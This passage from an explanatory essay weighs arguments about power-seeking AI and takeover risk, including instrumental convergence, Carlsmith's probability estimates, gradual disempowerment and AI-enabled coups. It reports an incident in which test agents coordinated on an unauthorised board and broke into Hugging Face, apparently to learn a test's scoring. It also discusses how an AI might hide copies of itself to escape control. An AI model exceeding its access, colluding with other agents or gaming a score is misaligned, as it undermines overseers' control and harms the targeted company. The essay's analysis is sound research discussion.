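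This is a good argument against an *instinct* to dominate. It does not rule out a machine that seeks control for some other reason.

### Why many goals make power useful

The ministry's AI has no survival instinct, but it can't reduce the deficit if somebody switches it off. It could also reduce the deficit faster with access to the tax system. Almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve if the machine keeps running, keeps the same goal and gains more resources. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro called tendencies to pursue these things "basic drives" in 2008 and argued that they would appear in advanced AI unless designers explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom's version is the instrumental convergence thesis, "instrumental" because the machine would value survival or money only as a means to its goal.

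Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized part of this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). To see the main step, suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one permanent outcome, or stay on and later choose among three others. If we know nothing about its goals, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most, so shutting down is its best choice one time in four. If staying on gave it 99 outcomes to choose from instead of three, shutting down would be best only one time in 100.

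Turner and colleagues measure power as an agent's average ability to get what it values, across the goals it might have:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *s* is the agent's current situation, *R*(*s*) is the reward it gets there, and *V*(*s*) is the total reward it could collect from there with the best plan. The discount rate *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves only the reward the agent can still influence, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1.

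They also do not assume that all goals are equally likely. They take any goal, swap the values it assigns to different outcomes, and count how many of the swapped versions favour each choice. If staying on can lead to every kind of future that shutting down can, and to others as well, at least as many versions favour staying on as favour shutting down.

The theorem has limits, some of which Turner and colleagues set out. Gaining power can be an indirect route to a goal. In one of their examples, the first of two moves leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3) but isn't more likely to be the best one. The original proof also covered only agents that choose perfectly, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends it to many imperfect ways of deciding, as long as changing the system's goal can redirect it towards different outcomes.

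### From useful power to catastrophe

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) thinks the usual argument merges three claims: that power would help many agents, that they will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law.

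He makes the same objection to the theorem. Suppose he could help an old woman across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of swapping the values he gives these four outcomes would make him favour a crime. But his honesty isn't a matter of luck, because he didn't acquire his values at random, and neither does an AI in training. We can therefore infer little about a particular system from a count of possible goals unless we also know how its developers trained it.

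Thorstad also suggests replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the machine can only do things like count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there and never leaving. So either the danger is easy to solve, or counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour. The second seems far more likely, and it weakens the theorem equally as grounds for alarm and for reassurance.

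Thorstad is less convincing on current models. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer quickly, it would give every human tumours to speed up research. The model answered no and gave sensible reasons. But a model's answer about a hypothetical act is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent with a task to finish. In the crisis games that Solopova and colleagues ran, the models' explanations were milder than their actions.

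Worried researchers can also reply that a few dangerous systems would be enough to justify their concern, even if most systems never sought power. Most people never try to seize a country, but many have throughout history. This reply supports treating power-seeking AI as a realistic risk, but not as the expected result of general ability.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents did seek access that nobody had given them, breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

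In the terms of the ministry example, these agents had ability, a task and more means than their testers intended, but no authority. They also obtained access as a step towards another goal, much as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. The incident is therefore good evidence that present systems can exceed their limits, and coordinate in doing so, even for something as minor as a test score.

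The break-in is much weaker evidence that the agents want lasting control over people. They were being tested on hacking, so the assignment encouraged attacks, and METR did not describe any plan by the agents to govern or disempower anyone. The break-in supports the second of Thorstad's three claims, that agents will pursue useful forms of power, but not the claim about catastrophe.

The slow response is a separate worry. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended, and OpenAI did not find that its agents were the likely attackers until 20 July, according to its technical report. People regained control, but a machine that aimed to keep its access would have had a week to hide copies of itself or its passwords.

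### Services that stop when the job is done

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that general AI could be a large collection of services, each of which does a bounded task with bounded resources and then stops, rather than one agent with long-term aims. In a finance ministry, one service would forecast tax revenue, another would draft legislation and a third would check the calculations. Together they could match a skilled staff, though none would have goals that extended beyond its own task.

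Carlsmith gives a 20% chance that there will be no strong incentive to build powerful planning systems even once they are feasible, mainly because collections of specialised systems might do the work instead.

But customers want the services joined together. An official tired of copying the forecast into the draft and the draft into the checker will ask for a program that does it overnight. If that program also has a deficit target and permission to try again when a draft fails, the ministry has an agent, although it bought only tools. Companies are already making this change. McKinsey's survey of large organisations shows that their use of agents is rising.

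Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI, goes further in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argues that any system able to design something that works in the real world must focus on consequences, which he counts as planning. He also doubts that a capable system built from deferential parts would itself be deferential.

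That doubt is reasonable, but whoever combines the services can still limit the resulting program. The ministry could give it a fixed budget and a deadline, block its access to the payment system and require a person to approve each step that is hard to undo. These limits would slow the work and make it more expensive. Drexler's argument therefore shows that people *could* have general ability without a powerful agent, but it leaves open whether they would accept the delay and expense.

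### Institutions and their competitors

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think institutions will have more control over that choice than most forecasters suppose. They regard AI as a "normal" technology comparable to electricity, in contrast to predictions that treat it as "a separate species", according to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), a Harvard research centre. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, such as a language model, from its use in a product, such as an AI code editor, and from the product's spread. The product first reaches early users, and slower changes in how people and organisations work come later. He sees a big gap between models and products, and warns that testing a model does not show whether a product is useful.

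A ministry could buy the best AI model available and still need years to change its laws, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. People could refuse to go ahead at any of these steps. AI has so far spread slowly through business and had little effect on profits, which fits this explanation well.

But if every step gives machines more control, slow adoption only delays the loss of human control. Carlsmith describes why that might happen. If a safe system costs more or does less than a risky one, cautious users fall behind unless everyone agrees to be cautious. A bank that checks every AI decision may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the pressure is stronger between armies. Institutions have the most control over adoption where one regulator covers all the competitors, as with robotaxis in California, and the least where the competitors are sovereign states.

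Accidents might make institutions more careful. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors, and that societies have largely refrained from cloning people. Soares expects governments to fail to act on such warnings. After COVID-19, he points out, they could not even ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, although its benefits are doubtful and only a few academics defend it. AI has much richer defenders. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but he still thinks that if a disaster killed 50 million people, governments would ban research and perhaps threaten war against countries that broke the bans. Both may be right, since a small accident is easier to explain away than a huge one.

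### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each event that would have to occur for machines to take over against people's wishes. He considered systems that make plans, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. Each probability assumes that the earlier events have happened, and all the events must happen by 2070.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
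|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
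| The result is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's estimates for each step gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The product is very sensitive to his inputs. It would be 11.6% if both of the 40% figures were 60%, and it ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for every step.

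Soares objects to the method as well as the numbers, because the number of steps can determine the answer. Someone who wants to sound reasonably uncertain will give each step something like 50%, which produces 12.5% with three steps and 1.6% with six, whatever the subject. Soares's own figures for a three-step version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he tried the six-step version he got 69%, and he suspected that the extra steps had lowered even his own answer.

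Multiplying the probabilities of several events is valid if each probability assumes that the earlier events have happened. Suppose three events each have a 50% chance. If they are unrelated, the chance of all three is 12.5%. But if one hidden cause, such as hopeless international coordination, makes either all three happen or none, the chance is 50%. The correct calculation is then 0.5 × 1 × 1, because once the first event happens, we know the hidden cause is present. People tend to forget this and use 50% for all three.

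Carlsmith replies that some predictions do require many separate things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then get struck by lightning while a shark eats you, multiplying the probabilities is right. His three-step version of his own argument also gave about 5%, but he had already settled on that figure before writing it, so the agreement is weak evidence.

He also admits that his steps leave out some ways a takeover could occur, and that most of the people he discusses the subject with share his concern. The 5% is best read as one careful person's judgment, useful mainly for finding where others disagree. Soares and Carlsmith differ most over whether safe systems are hard to build and whether people would correct a failure in time. Neither man thinks takeover follows from general ability alone. On Carlsmith's original figures, even if the first step were certain,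 the chance of this kind of catastrophe would be only 8%.

### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control through ordinary incentives, without a sudden leap in AI or any hostile or power-seeking system. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can replace people in enough of these roles, organisations have less reason to look after them, and people have less to bargain with.

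In a hypothetical finance ministry, an AI drafts the budget in the first year and 200 economists check it. The drafts are good, so the ministry stops replacing economists who leave. After ten years, six remain. They can read the budget but can't draft an alternative, and other ministries now use AI that requires the budget in a form no person could prepare by hand. The minister still signs it, but if she refused, she would have nothing to put in its place. Her legal authority now gives her little power, even though nobody decided that a machine should control public spending.

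*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes an economic version, in which AI displaces so many workers that people can't afford basic needs. It concludes that much of the prevention would have to come after companies release their systems, through how society adopts them and supports those who lose work. A safety test before release would not detect the problem, because each system might behave exactly as its makers intended.

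*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalls while AI still needs frequent human help, the economists keep their jobs and their influence. Wars, electricity shortages or public opposition could also interrupt progress.

A government can also delegate a decision without giving it up permanently. Many elected governments let central bankers set interest rates, and parliaments can take that power back by changing the law. This works because other people know how to set interest rates. The ministry could protect itself similarly by keeping enough economists to write a rival budget and having them write one every few years. It would have to pay them even in years when nothing went wrong, so their jobs would be an obvious target for cuts.

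Economic dependence does not determine political outcomes by itself either. Some oil-rich governments need little tax from their citizens and largely ignore them, which is roughly what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Norway also became rich from oil, but it was already a stable democracy and has remained one. Voters who still have rights, courts and a free press could decide to tax AI profits and share them. Norway's example suggests that countries should secure those institutions before people lose their economic importance, because people would have less leverage to demand them afterwards.

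Gradual disempowerment is a plausible direction of change, but there is little evidence that it has begun. Few companies in McKinsey's survey report that AI has reduced their workforce, and no government has put software in charge of a whole ministry. Proponents of the hypothesis would answer that an early stage would look like this.

### A few people ruling through machines

Zador and LeCun end their article by saying that even in the worst case "the robots will remain under our command". That is comforting only if "our" means nearly everyone. Obedient machines could be the danger if only a president and a dozen loyal officials command them.

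Rulers have always needed other people to use force for them, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal only to him. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI that the state then uses widely, or a small group could gain sole access to the most capable systems.

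Suppose a ruler staging a coup needs ten unit commanders to obey, and each has an 80% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If machines that follow any order from the ruler replace eight of the units, only two commanders must obey, and the chance that both do is 64%. These figures are invented, and real commanders watch one another, so one refusal can lead to many. The machines in this example make the coup more likely to succeed just by following orders, which requires neither general AI nor aims of their own.

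General AI would extend the problem beyond the army. A ruler also depends on clerks who collect taxes, engineers who run power stations and officials who draft decrees, and any of them can go on strike. If software could do all that work, a strike would no longer hurt the ruler much.

Today's drones still need people to launch, load and repair them. An army that replaced its soldiers with machines might depend instead on its technicians, who can also refuse orders. But a small group of technicians is easier to watch, pay or threaten than an army of conscripts, and software such as Maven can already sharply reduce the staff needed to select targets.

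Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want independent experts to inspect important systems for hidden loyalties, and governments to spread access to capable AI among several institutions. They also propose that AI should refuse to help with a coup. A contract that permits "all lawful uses" would allow such a refusal, since overthrowing a constitution is unlawful. But a president who cancels an election will say that the law allows it, and a drone ordered to guard a closed parliament cannot easily judge who is right. Soldiers often can't either, but they decide individually, whereas thousands of drones running the same software would all make the same decision.
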